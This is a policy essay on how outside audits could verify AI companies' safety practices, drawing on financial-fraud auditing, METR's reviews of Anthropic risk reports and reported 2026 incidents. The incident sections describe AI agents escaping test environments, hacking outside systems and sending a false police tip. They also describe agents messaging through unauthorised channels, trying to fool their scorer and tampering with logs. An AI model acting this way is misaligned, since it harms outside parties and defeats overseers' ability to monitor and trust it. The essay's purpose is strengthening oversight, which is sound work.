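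Employees often know about a problem long before an auditor could find it. Basu mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Legal protection for whistleblowers would make it safer for staff to take such warnings to a regulator. Supporters of auditing mostly agree. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that many of their recommendations depend on, or at least benefit strongly from, whistleblower protections, disclosure rules and clear liability. But whistleblowers can't report what nobody has noticed, so they wouldn't have exposed Anthropic's break-ins any sooner.

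Some critics would stop or delay the most dangerous development until companies can show that they control it. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training of their new models after the July incidents, then largely resumed once they had strengthened their safeguards. Both companies have spoken in favour of coordinating a slower pace. Fist and colleagues aren't certain that the benefits of slowing down would outweigh the costs, particularly if the government implemented the policy badly.

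A coordinated pause would also need auditors of some kind. A company that stopped training would want proof that its rivals had stopped too, and somebody would have to inspect their data centres to get it.

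## How checking a process differs from catching misconduct

Suppose an AI company says that its engineers enter every training run in a register, and that a separate program monitors the model for dangerous abilities and attempts to cheat on its tests. An inspector visiting the company's data centre could check that staff followed this procedure, look for a run that someone kept secret, or find out whether the company's computers would allow a secret run.

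Process-compliance assurance means checking that staff followed the procedure. Detection means looking for secret runs, and prevention means making them impossible or too risky to attempt.

| Task | Question | Useful evidence | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process-compliance assurance | Did staff follow the procedure? | The written rule and a sample of the records that staff keep under it | The procedure is weak, or the records are false or incomplete |
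| Detection | Did something wrong happen, perhaps in secret? | Records that the wrongdoers don't control, tips, surprise inspections | Nobody looks in the right place, or the wrongdoers control all the evidence |
| Prevention | Could anything stop people from doing it, or put them off trying? | Attempts to get round the control, a list of who can switch it off, the likely penalties | Someone senior overrides the control, or the gain outweighs the risk |

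An auditor can't infer much about a company's record-keeping, conduct or controls from evidence about the other two. A company whose register appears complete might have trained a model without recording it. Another company's register might be full of gaps only because its engineers dislike filling in forms. And an investigator might find no secret training run at a company where anyone could have started one, because nobody wanted to.

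Finding a secret training run a year later may be soon enough to punish the manager who hid it, but by then the company may have used the model for months, or thieves may have copied it. Prevention has to work before the run starts. Successful prevention leaves little evidence, because nobody can count the secret runs that people decided against.

The outside auditor's job under the White House Accord is mainly process-compliance assurance.

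### A sample of 60 training runs

Suppose the register lists 10,000 training runs for 2026, most of them small experiments. The auditor picks 60 at random, asks for the monitoring program's logs, and checks that the program was on throughout each run.

If p is the share of registered runs in which monitoring lapsed, the chance that any one run passes is 1 − p. The chance that all 60 pass is (1 − p)^60, so the chance of finding at least one lapse is 1 − (1 − p)^60.

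| Runs without proper monitoring | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 500 of the 10,000 registered runs (5%) | 95% |
| 100 of the 10,000 (1%) | 45% |
| 10 of the 10,000 (0.1%) | 6% |
| Any number of runs that nobody registered | 0% |

Checking a sample of runs works well for detecting carelessness. If engineers forget to turn on the monitor for one run in 20, the auditor will almost certainly notice. But someone who wants to train a model without monitoring may need to do it only once or twice a year, and the auditor will probably miss it. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of ten bad runs among 10,000, the auditor would have to check more than 2,500.

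If all 60 runs pass, the auditor can be about 95% confident that monitoring lapsed in fewer than 5% of the registered runs, which could still mean several hundred lapses. The auditor could do better by checking the 50 largest runs and sampling the rest, since the most capable models usually come from large runs. Auditors of payments similarly check every very large transfer.

Even a larger sample cannot reveal a run that is missing from the register. The auditor could check all 10,000 entries and truthfully report that staff had monitored every registered run. The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises a lapse, so a convincing forged log would pass.

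### Starting from the computing bills

The people whose work the auditor is checking also keep the register, so they could leave a training run out of it. But training a large model takes thousands of chips for weeks. If the company rents its computers, the auditor can get the bills directly from the cloud provider and compare them with the register.

Suppose the bills for 2026 show 500 million chip-hours, where a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. The registered training runs account for 290 million, serving customers for 170 million, and tests, repairs and idle time for 30 million. That leaves 10 million chip-hours unexplained, which is only 2% of the total but enough to run 10,000 chips for about six weeks.

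The auditor can then ask who used those chips and who approved the work. The explanation may be mundane, such as a batch of runs that crashed before anyone registered them. Either way, the auditor has tested whether the register is complete. Payment auditors start from the bank's records for the same reason.

Checking computing bills for secret training runs has limits. A company that owns its data centres produces its own usage records, so the auditor would need records the company doesn't control, such as the electricity supplier's meter readings. Staff could disguise a secret run as customer traffic. A short run that gives an existing model a dangerous skill might also use too few chip-hours to stand out. Bills are most useful for finding large secret runs, which are the hardest to hide.

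### What auditing standards require on fraud

Auditors of company accounts already have rules about looking for deception. The main ones are IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), which applies to accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, and PCAOB's *AS 2401*, which applies to audits of American listed companies. Under both, the auditor must seek reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from a mistake or fraud.

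Some of the compulsory tests would transfer well to AI safety. Under the international standard, auditors must assume at every company that managers might override the controls, however honest they seem. The auditors must therefore test journal entries, the individual records that make up the accounts, and get evidence that the list of entries is complete. An AI auditor could do the same with manual changes to the monitoring system, such as deleted alerts or raised thresholds.

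Auditors must also look back at managers' earlier estimates to see how they turned out and whether the managers may have been biased. They could review an AI company's past predictions about its models in the same way. If the company repeatedly predicted that a model couldn't do something and customers soon found that it could, the auditor should be more sceptical of the next prediction.

Some of the tests must be unpredictable. The PCAOB's examples are counting cash without warning and watching a stock count on an unexpected date. An AI auditor might arrive unannounced and ask to see every job running on the company's chips.

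The standards also give managers and the board the main responsibility for preventing and detecting fraud. Auditors don't decide whether anyone has broken the law, and PCAOB's *Fraud Risk Resources* explains that their duty concerns fraud that makes the financial statements materially wrong. Hiding a dangerous test result would fall outside that duty unless it also distorted the accounts.

Even a properly planned audit may miss a material fraud. Auditors following AS 2401 rarely check that documents are authentic, and the PCAOB doesn't expect them to be experts in forgery. The international standard requires auditors to investigate if they have reason to think a document is false. The IAASB adds that the limits of an audit don't excuse an auditor who settles for unpersuasive evidence.

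Neither standard would apply to an AI safety audit, because both cover financial statements. A practitioner who used ISAE 3000 would have to ask managers about intentional misstatements but wouldn't have to run these tests. The company and its auditor could add the tests to their contract. Otherwise, the safety audit could be worse at detecting deception than the audit of the company's accounts.

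### How managers defeat controls

Managers can often get around controls that work well against other employees. A research director might use an administrator's password to start a training run without the monitor, or might tell a junior engineer that a project doesn't belong in the register. According to the IAASB, auditors are more likely to miss fraud by managers than by other employees, because managers can often manipulate records and override controls.

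Collusion can defeat even controls that no single person can override. If the director, the engineer and the person who keeps the logs agree on a story, an auditor who interviews them separately will hear the same account three times. The PCAOB warns that people who collude can present false evidence that controls have been operating effectively. An auditor who accepts that evidence will miss the misconduct and also reach the wrong conclusion about compliance.

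The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash, about a quarter of its balance sheet, probably didn't exist. EY had approved its accounts for about a decade. Wirecard claimed that trustees held the money in Asian bank accounts. According to the Financial Times, EY relied for several years on documents and screenshots from a trustee and Wirecard, without getting confirmation directly from the bank in Singapore. By 2020 the money was supposedly at two banks in the Philippines, and both said the documents about it were false.

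EY argued that even a very thorough audit might not uncover a fraud involving people in several countries. That is true of some frauds, but writing to the bank is a simple test, and auditors had learned from the McKesson & Robbins fraud 80 years earlier to write directly to a company's customers. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other businesses of public interest.

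Journalists reported signs of misconduct at Wirecard well before its auditor did. The Financial Times began publishing insiders' allegations about the company's Asian business in January 2019. Public inspectors can also trust the wrong people. Germany's financial regulator responded to the reports by temporarily banning investors from betting against Wirecard's shares, and it filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's reporters.

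### The expectation gap

When a company like Wirecard collapses, investors ask why the auditor didn't catch the fraud, and the auditor replies that no audit can catch every fraud. The "expectation gap" is accountants' term for the difference between what the public expects of an audit and what auditors accept as their job. IAASB (2025) said it revised its fraud standard in response to worldwide scrutiny of the auditor's role in detecting fraud. Under the revised standard, if fraud was among the most significant matters in the audit of a listed company, the auditor's report must discuss it under a heading that makes this clear.

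The public sometimes expects the impossible from auditors, but auditors can also define their job too narrowly. The SEC's *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection* warns that an auditor with the wrong mindset may be less sceptical, less likely to detect fraud, and may even fail in their duty to the public.

In other cases, the auditor answers a narrower question than the one readers care about. A 2012 FTC order required Facebook to have an independent assessor examine its privacy programme every two years. For February 2015 to February 2017, the assessor, PwC, concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were effective enough to give reasonable assurance that they protected users' information.

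In December 2015, the Guardian reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica was using Facebook profile data that an academic had collected through a personality quiz. Facebook asked for the data to be deleted but didn't warn the people it belonged to. In 2018, after a former employee of the consultancy spoke to journalists, Facebook said that the quiz app might have gathered data on up to 87 million people, most of whom had never used it.

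PwC had tested a statement by Facebook's managers about the company's own controls. But the data had left through an app, and Facebook at the time allowed apps to collect information about their users' friends. After that, Facebook relied largely on the developer's promise to follow its rules. PwC's conclusion may be defensible as a finding about Facebook's procedures, but anyone who took it to mean that outsiders weren't misusing Facebook data would have been wrong. The FTC replaced the order with a stricter one in 2019.

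People could make the same mistake about AI audits. Auditors could reduce that risk by stating on the first page of the report which job they did. For instance, they might write, "We tested whether staff monitored 60 registered training runs, but we did not search for unregistered runs."

### When the risk of being caught deters people

An audit can also prevent misconduct by deterring people who are considering it. The IAASB describes deterrence as persuading people not to commit fraud "because of the likelihood of detection and punishment", so an audit that never leads to a penalty won't deter much.

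Suppose a company could release a model a month early and earn an extra $50 million by training it in secret without monitoring. Let d be the chance that someone catches the company and F the penalty it would then pay. A company that cares only about money will be deterred if the expected penalty, d × F, is greater than $50 million.

If the company's only risk is a 6% chance that an auditor's sample will expose the lapse, the penalty has to exceed about $830 million to deter the company. California's maximum of $1 million per violation wouldn't be enough even if discovery were certain. The maximum European fine for a company with $50 billion in turnover is $1.5 billion, which could be enough if the company's conduct broke the AI Act and the Commission imposed more than half of that amount.

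A higher chance of detection reduces the penalty needed for deterrence. If the auditor also compared the register with the computing bills and this raised the chance to 50%, any penalty above $100 million would be enough. But if the run isn't in the register and the auditor checks only the register, the audit doesn't raise the chance of detection, so no penalty is large enough to make the audit a deterrent.

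Personal consequences can do more than a fine paid by shareholders to deter the person who decides whether to hide the run. A research director who expects a $500,000 bonus for an early release might lose a job and reputation worth $5 million if someone finds out. A chance of detection above 10% should deter that director, even if the company would be willing to pay the fine.

Deterring misconduct depends on how likely people think they are to be caught. If the auditor announces in September that a team will sample 60 registered runs in November, a dishonest manager knows what to clean up beforehand. Surprise inspections deter more because nobody can be sure what the inspectors will look at.

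The calculation also assumes that people know they are doing something wrong. The PCAOB explains that fraud usually involves an incentive or pressure, an opportunity, and a way to justify the act to oneself. Fraud can begin without a plan, as when managers regard a false figure as a temporary problem that better results will soon fix. Similarly, an engineer under pressure to meet a release date might leave out an alarming test result because it looks like a glitch. Someone who doesn't think of this as concealment may not think about the penalty either. Nobody can fine a model, so preventing model misbehaviour depends on technical safeguards.

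### Who exposes corporate fraud

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) is the best-known study of how large frauds come to light. The researchers started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2004, then removed those that involved small or foreign companies, had been dismissed, or looked frivolous. This left 216 alleged frauds at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. For each one, they searched the news coverage, typically about 800 articles, to identify who first exposed it.

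Employees exposed 17% of the fraud cases, the media and industry regulators 13% each, auditors 10%, and the SEC 7%. The person newspapers called the whistleblower was not always the first to expose the fraud. Sherron Watkins became famous as Enron's whistleblower, but the researchers credit the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal.

Dyck and colleagues think access to information explains part of this pattern. Employees and industry regulators often come across signs of fraud in their ordinary work, while outsiders have to look for them. At an AI company, an engineer who shares a group of chips with another team might notice a strange job long before an annual audit. However, fewer outsiders see an AI company's training runs than see a hospital's bills or a manufacturer's deliveries.

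In October 2002, the American auditing profession adopted a stricter standard on fraud, which became the basis for AS 2401. The share of fraud cases that auditors exposed rose from 6% before the change to 24% afterwards. Enron's collapse and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had put auditors under pressure at the same time, so the standard probably doesn't explain the whole increase. Still, the increase is evidence that detection isn't hopeless. An auditor was more likely to lose a client after exposing its fraud, which is one reason it matters who chooses and pays the auditor.

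Employees who exposed fraud took even greater risks. Of those the researchers could name, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. Money seems to encourage employees to come forward. In healthcare, where people who report fraud against the government are more likely to qualify for a share of the money it recovers, employees exposed 41% of frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

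The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) studies a wider range of cases, including thefts by junior staff. For ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), fraud examiners submitted details of 2,402 cases they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, and more than half the tips came from employees. Internal audit found 15%, management review 13%, and external audit only 2%, even though 83% of the organisations had external audits of their accounts.

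The 2% figure makes external auditors look worse than they are. Half of the cases involved losses of $104,000 or less, which would often be too small to matter to an auditor of a large company's accounts. The frauds that external auditors found typically cost more than twice as much as those exposed by tips. Examiners also chose which cases to submit, so the sample isn't representative of all fraud.

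The two studies also can't count frauds that never came to light or that the prospect of an audit prevented. If a finance director decides against inventing a customer because the auditor would write to it, nobody will record that as a success for the auditor. The numbers are useful for comparing ways of exposing known frauds, but we can't use them to work out how much fraud there would be without audits.

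Some of ACFE's other findings are relevant to designing AI audits. At organisations that used surprise audits, frauds typically lasted 8 months, compared with 16 months elsewhere, and the typical loss was half as large. At organisations with an independent audit committee, frauds lasted 12 months rather than 15, and losses were 20% smaller. These are correlations, and organisations that use surprise audits probably take other precautions as well. But they fit the view that people find it harder to hide things from an inspector they aren't expecting.

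The cases also show the limits of controls. Examiners blamed 33% of the frauds mainly on a lack of controls and another 19% on someone overriding existing controls. In 49% of cases, two or more people worked together. The typical loss was $324,000 when three or more people took part, compared with $55,000 when one person acted alone.

### Whether weak controls predict fraud

Checking controls might seem useless against fraud at the top if managers can override them. Thomas Golden, a PwC partner and fraud specialist, said in 2006 that controls had "little to no effect against collusion", which he thought was present in most significant accounting frauds. The American Accounting Association's *Much criticized though it has been, this financial rule* (2017) describes critics who went further, arguing that dishonest executives would want strong controls because these would stop junior staff from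 stealing first and make the executives' own fraud harder to discover.

Donelson, Ege and McInnis (2017), in *Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud*, tested whether companies whose auditors reported material weaknesses were more likely to have a fraud by top managers come to light later. Material weaknesses are faults in the controls serious enough that a material error in the accounts could get through, and Sarbanes-Oxley requires auditors of larger listed companies to report them. The researchers identified frauds from settled shareholder lawsuits and from enforcement actions by the SEC and the Justice Department.

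In a 2015 draft, Donelson and colleagues compared companies that had reported weaknesses between 2004 and 2007 with similar companies that hadn't. Fraud later came to light at 2.49% of the companies with weaknesses and 0.92% of the others. A statistical analysis of the wider sample also found a higher risk of fraud for companies with weaknesses.

The whole association with fraud came from weaknesses that affected the company generally, such as a poor internal audit function or too little accounting expertise. Weaknesses in a single process didn't predict fraud, and only five of the frauds occurred in the same area as a specific weakness the auditor had reported. By analogy, an AI company whose internal auditors can't see the training logs may be more worrying than one whose engineers sometimes fill in the register late.

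The association between weak controls and fraud remained when the researchers excluded cases in which the legal complaint mentioned the weakness and allowed for extra work by auditors in the following year. They made these checks because a bad report might attract investigators, who then find frauds that would have stayed hidden elsewhere. Companies with weaknesses also scored higher on a measure of fraud risk that uses only the figures in their accounts. This makes extra scrutiny a less convincing explanation, although the study still can't prove that weak controls caused the frauds.

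A report on controls is a poor way to identify individual wrongdoers. At more than 97% of the companies with weaknesses in one study, no fraud came to light during the study. Its published version covered about 14,000 opinions from auditors and 127 frauds, according to the American Accounting Association. Auditors had reported a material weakness before only 36 of those frauds came to light.

In 36 of the fraud cases, the auditors had warned that the company's controls were weak. About three-quarters of these frauds were already under way at the time of the audit, so the auditors were right about the controls but missed the fraud itself.

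## What outside reviews of AI companies have found

The auditors that AI companies promised to hire under the Accord haven't reported yet, so the best evidence about outside checks comes from METR's reviews of a few company documents and from the incidents that became public in 2026.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

One part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers "misalignment in high-stakes settings", the danger that a model with access to important systems will pursue aims its developers never intended. Anthropic judged the risk of a catastrophe from this to be low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), from ai.rud.is, notes that the company's previous report called the risk "very low".

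Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", which would let them do harm unnoticed. It also thinks they are very unlikely to have severe, widespread misalignment that nobody has discovered, partly because of its experience with earlier models and its tests on the current ones. If a model did try something harmful, Anthropic expects its monitoring and other safeguards to prevent a catastrophe in most cases.

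METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low. But *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) credited this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to the safeguards and the training meant to align the models.

An invented example shows why the reason matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has harmful aims, a 1% chance that a model with such aims could carry out a catastrophic plan, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would fail to stop it. Multiplying these gives a 0.05% risk of catastrophe. If the next model's greater capability raises the 1% to 50%, the risk rises to 2.5%, even though its aims and the safeguards are no worse.

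METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had already relied on the limited abilities of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The argument was reasonable both times, but it weakens as models become more capable. Anthropic will eventually need good evidence about its models' aims and its safeguards, and METR didn't find enough of it. Jurkovic and colleagues called the August report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

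Anthropic lists several limitations of the report, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes and that abilities may change suddenly as models get larger. It is also less confident in its safeguards against the worst kind of misalignment, in which a model is misaligned throughout and nobody knows. Anthropic thinks the safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe in that case.

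METR's researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic left some examples out of the public version that made METR think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so readers can't check them. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions after it read the draft.

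An auditor would consider this weak evidence because all of it came from the company under review. If Anthropic had been mistaken about whether a monitor was running, METR would have repeated the mistake.

### What a compliance review would have concluded

If an accounting firm had received the same internal report and had to decide only whether Anthropic followed its own framework, Anthropic would probably have passed. The firm would have checked that Anthropic had written a risk report, covered the dangers the framework names, reached a conclusion on each and arranged the required reviews.

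The firm would also have listed exceptions. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) covers several lapses that Anthropic disclosed in its own risk report. In one case, AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. In another, Anthropic's training process exposed models' written reasoning to grading, which can teach a model to write what the grader likes instead of describing what it is doing.

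The firm's conclusion might have read, "Anthropic followed its process for assessing this risk, apart from the lapses it disclosed." That could be accurate, but readers wouldn't learn from it that the low rating depended mostly on what the models couldn't yet do.

A compliance review could have done better than METR at finding a gap in Anthropic's classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for dangerous content. Anthropic disclosed in August that it had failed to notice the gap for eleven months. According to ai.rud.is, the discovery led Anthropic to revise its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. An auditor who tested the classifiers throughout the year might have found the gap much sooner. If it affected one conversation in 20, a small random sample would probably have been enough. Nobody could have found the gap by reading a risk report that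 Anthropic wrote before it knew about the problem.

Compliance is harder to separate from adequacy when a framework contains a technical threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's claims about AI that automates AI research. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already.

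No one can tell from meeting minutes whether a company has crossed its own threshold, even though this is a compliance question. An auditor without technical staff could confirm that the right people met, looked at the evidence and recorded that the models were below the threshold. METR could challenge that judgement because it had a private version of the risk report and a large amount of other internal data.

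METR said in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the companion to the review, that it could share its main conclusions freely but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also said that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so another expert with the same access might have reached a different view. According to ETV Bharat, one finding made public was that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

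The public got an unredacted review based on one document in October, and a heavily redacted account of a much deeper investigation in November. The newer agreements with evaluators limit what Anthropic can redact, but redactions can still keep some findings from the public.

Outside criticism has led to changes in at least one case. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic agreed to make changes, and METR published its original review alongside an updated one, with an appendix explaining the differences. Compliance reviewers would have had little reason to ask for those changes, because a company can satisfy a rule that requires it to make an argument even if the argument is weak.

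METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) described gaps in what OpenAI's internal monitoring covered. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) reports that the company has since extended that coverage.

### Who noticed the incidents of 2026

The incidents of 2026 are a different kind of evidence because something had already gone wrong in each one. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June. The agents hacked Hugging Face in July. Anthropic's Claude models broke into outside systems in four separate cases. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that, in another case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 used a Philadelphia police website to send a false tip about an unsolved murder.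 Another Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test.

In the table, a routine controls audit means an annual audit in which auditors read the company's rules, check that the controls are in place and test a sample of records. The last column is a judgement, since no such audit took place.

| What the model did | Who noticed | How long until disclosure | Could a routine controls audit have caught it? |
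|---|---|---|---|
| Hacked Hugging Face (OpenAI, July) | Hugging Face announced the intrusion before OpenAI said its agents were responsible | About 10 days from the main attack to OpenAI's statement | Probably not; hostile testing might have exposed the weak isolation |
| Broke into outside systems (Anthropic, four cases from January onwards) | Anthropic, in retrospective searches | Over three months for the earliest case in the first disclosure; seven to eight months for the January case | Probably, if the auditor tested whether the "offline" environments were offline |
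| Breached a Medicare data portal (OpenAI, June) | Probably OpenAI, since the Australian government had to be told | About three months before the government knew | Perhaps, by testing which outside systems agents could reach |
| Sent a false tip to Philadelphia police (Anthropic, July) | Anthropic, in a later investigation; the police had marked the tip as spam | About two months | Perhaps, by testing whether agents could submit forms on live websites |
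| Submitted visa applications (Anthropic) | Probably Anthropic, which reported actions on US government websites on 9 October | Unclear | Perhaps, by the same test |

The four break-ins by Anthropic's models are the strongest argument for a controls audit. All of them happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the environment online. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner.

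An auditor could have tried to open a public web page from inside the test environment, which takes about a minute. This would have caught the fault before any model used it, if the auditor had also tested environments built by partners instead of relying on a document that described them as offline.

Checking a small sample of the models' records would almost certainly have missed the break-ins. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model wrote and did, and found three of the break-ins. If each appeared in only one transcript, a random sample of 60 would have had about a 1 in 800 chance of including any of them. Finding events this rare requires searching all the records, which AI now makes practical.

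Even that search missed a set of transcripts from environments with internet access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for METR, and they contained the fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January. METR hadn't discovered anything yet. Anthropic learned that its records were incomplete because it had to assemble a full set for an outsider.

Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found only the same four cases to be serious. That is reassuring, although Anthropic was using its own model to look for misbehaviour by its own models.

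The January case also shows that an outside review can do little about a problem the company doesn't know it has. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. The break-in had already happened when METR began, but Anthropic didn't find it for about another six months, so it couldn't have told METR. This isn't a failure of METR's review, which covered a somewhat different risk.

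After a network was left open by mistake, AI models broke into other people's systems. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (thezvi), a critic recalls that Anthropic told Congress the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later backed away from the statement. Dario Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. The open network doesn't explain why the models broke into those systems. A controls audit might have found the misconfiguration, but someone would still have had to test how the models behaved once they were on the network.

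Since then, Anthropic has added a program that monitors for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet, as described in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The program blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Auditors could test this control by triggering it in a few dozen environments and checking whether anyone responds.

### Why Hugging Face was harder to catch

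OpenAI (2026) says its models circumvented the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, communicated through unauthorised channels and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. An audit that covered only released models would have missed it.

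Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research investigated how the agents behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents were exchanging messages through a shared store of software packages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for ways to fool the program that scored them. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, hoping to find clues about how the scoring worked.

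An auditor reviewing this set-up might well have found a written isolation rule and a separate environment for each agent, and passed both. To find the weakness, a tester would have had to ask what the agents shared and try to send a message through it.

The agents also tampered with evidence. In about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, an agent succeeded in making parts of the record show a different command from the one it ran. The tampering was all small in scale, and the agents seem to have been trying to trick the automatic scorer rather than people. Still, auditors usually worry about employees falsifying records, and here the models did it, so an auditor of AI agents would need logs that the agents can't edit.

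The digital forensics company ElcomSoft (2026) reports that Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model was involved or who was running it. OpenAI identified the agents as its own on 21 July. So the intrusion became public because the victim noticed it, as many ordinary hacks do.

### How much a handful of cases can prove

The table's five rows come from only two companies, so they are not a representative sample. An attempt that a company's monitoring stops in time rarely becomes a public incident, so the table can't show how often monitoring works. It also leaves out incidents that nobody has found. A company that searches its records thoroughly and publishes what it finds will have more rows than one that does neither, so the absence of Google, Meta and xAI doesn't show that they are safer.

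The full number of incidents is certainly larger. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. Evaluators sometimes find these problems too. The UK's AI Security Institute reported an incident in its own testing of Claude Mythos 5.

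None of the incidents in the table was exposed by an employee, although employees exposed 17% of the corporate frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied. If the same share applied to AI incidents, five independent cases would still have a 39% chance of including none exposed by an employee. Employees have raised other concerns. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned this autumn and said that AI companies weren't being nearly careful enough, as quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*.

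The cases at least show that a company can take months to notice that its model has broken into someone else's system, as Anthropic did. They also show that compliance checks can help against model misbehaviour, since a simple check could have found the open network.

### Late disclosure and California's lawsuit

People decided when to disclose the models' intrusions, but a delay isn't misconduct if the company doesn't know what happened. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began its review and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. It published its findings a week later. Most of the delay came from Anthropic not looking earlier, which may have been careless but wasn't concealment.

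An auditor can check the part of the delay that a company controls by comparing when staff first recorded an incident with when they told the victim. This is ordinary process-compliance work, and it could expose misconduct if managers had deliberately withheld the news. But the company needs a deadline for the auditor to test against. California's 15-day deadline for reporting serious incidents starts when a company discovers one, so a company that never searches its records may never have to report.

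Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies often disclosed such incidents weeks or months after they happened, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. In September, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents, in which it promised to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain". An auditor would struggle to tell exactly when a company had broken that promise.

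The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack didn't examine OpenAI's conduct. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, and OpenAI shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts with them. But the agreed scope excluded earlier incidents in training, the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, the company's own investigation and its planned repairs. Their report therefore doesn't show whether managers ignored earlier warnings or whether the repairs are good enough. According to OpenAI (2026), its board committee on safety and security oversaw the company's own review, and the company also brought in the security firm CrowdStrike.

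California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

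The state alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that the company kept testing more powerful models despite evidence that its security couldn't reliably contain them, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. Bonta called the July attack "entirely foreseeable", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

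Other allegations, if true, would be misconduct by people at OpenAI. California claims that OpenAI assured the public its tests ran under strict controls and constant oversight, while the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigation. The complaint says OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages.

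A controls audit could help show whether managers ignored a warning sign or missed it. If an auditor had told managers in May that nobody was watching some of the tests, they could hardly say in July that they had believed oversight was constant. Without such a report, the state has to reconstruct what they knew from internal records. The state can ask a judge to compel OpenAI to produce them, whereas an evaluator has to negotiate for access.

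OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards, and would keep working constructively with the attorney general. No court has yet tested the state's allegations.

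## Who chooses and pays the auditor

An evaluator who must negotiate with a company for access may also want its next contract. Suppose an AI company pays a firm $1 million a year to test its safeguards, and the firm finds that the monitoring program misses half of the break-ins staged to test it. The company may hire someone else next year if the firm reports this plainly, but the firm will probably keep the client if it agrees to treat that test as outside the scope of the audit.

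Defenders of private auditing expect professional rules and concern for its reputation to make an audit firm report what it finds. Critics such as Scholl expect the fee to influence the firm more. Four economists tested a version of this question in India, using audits of factory pollution instead of AI models.

### The Gujarat experiment

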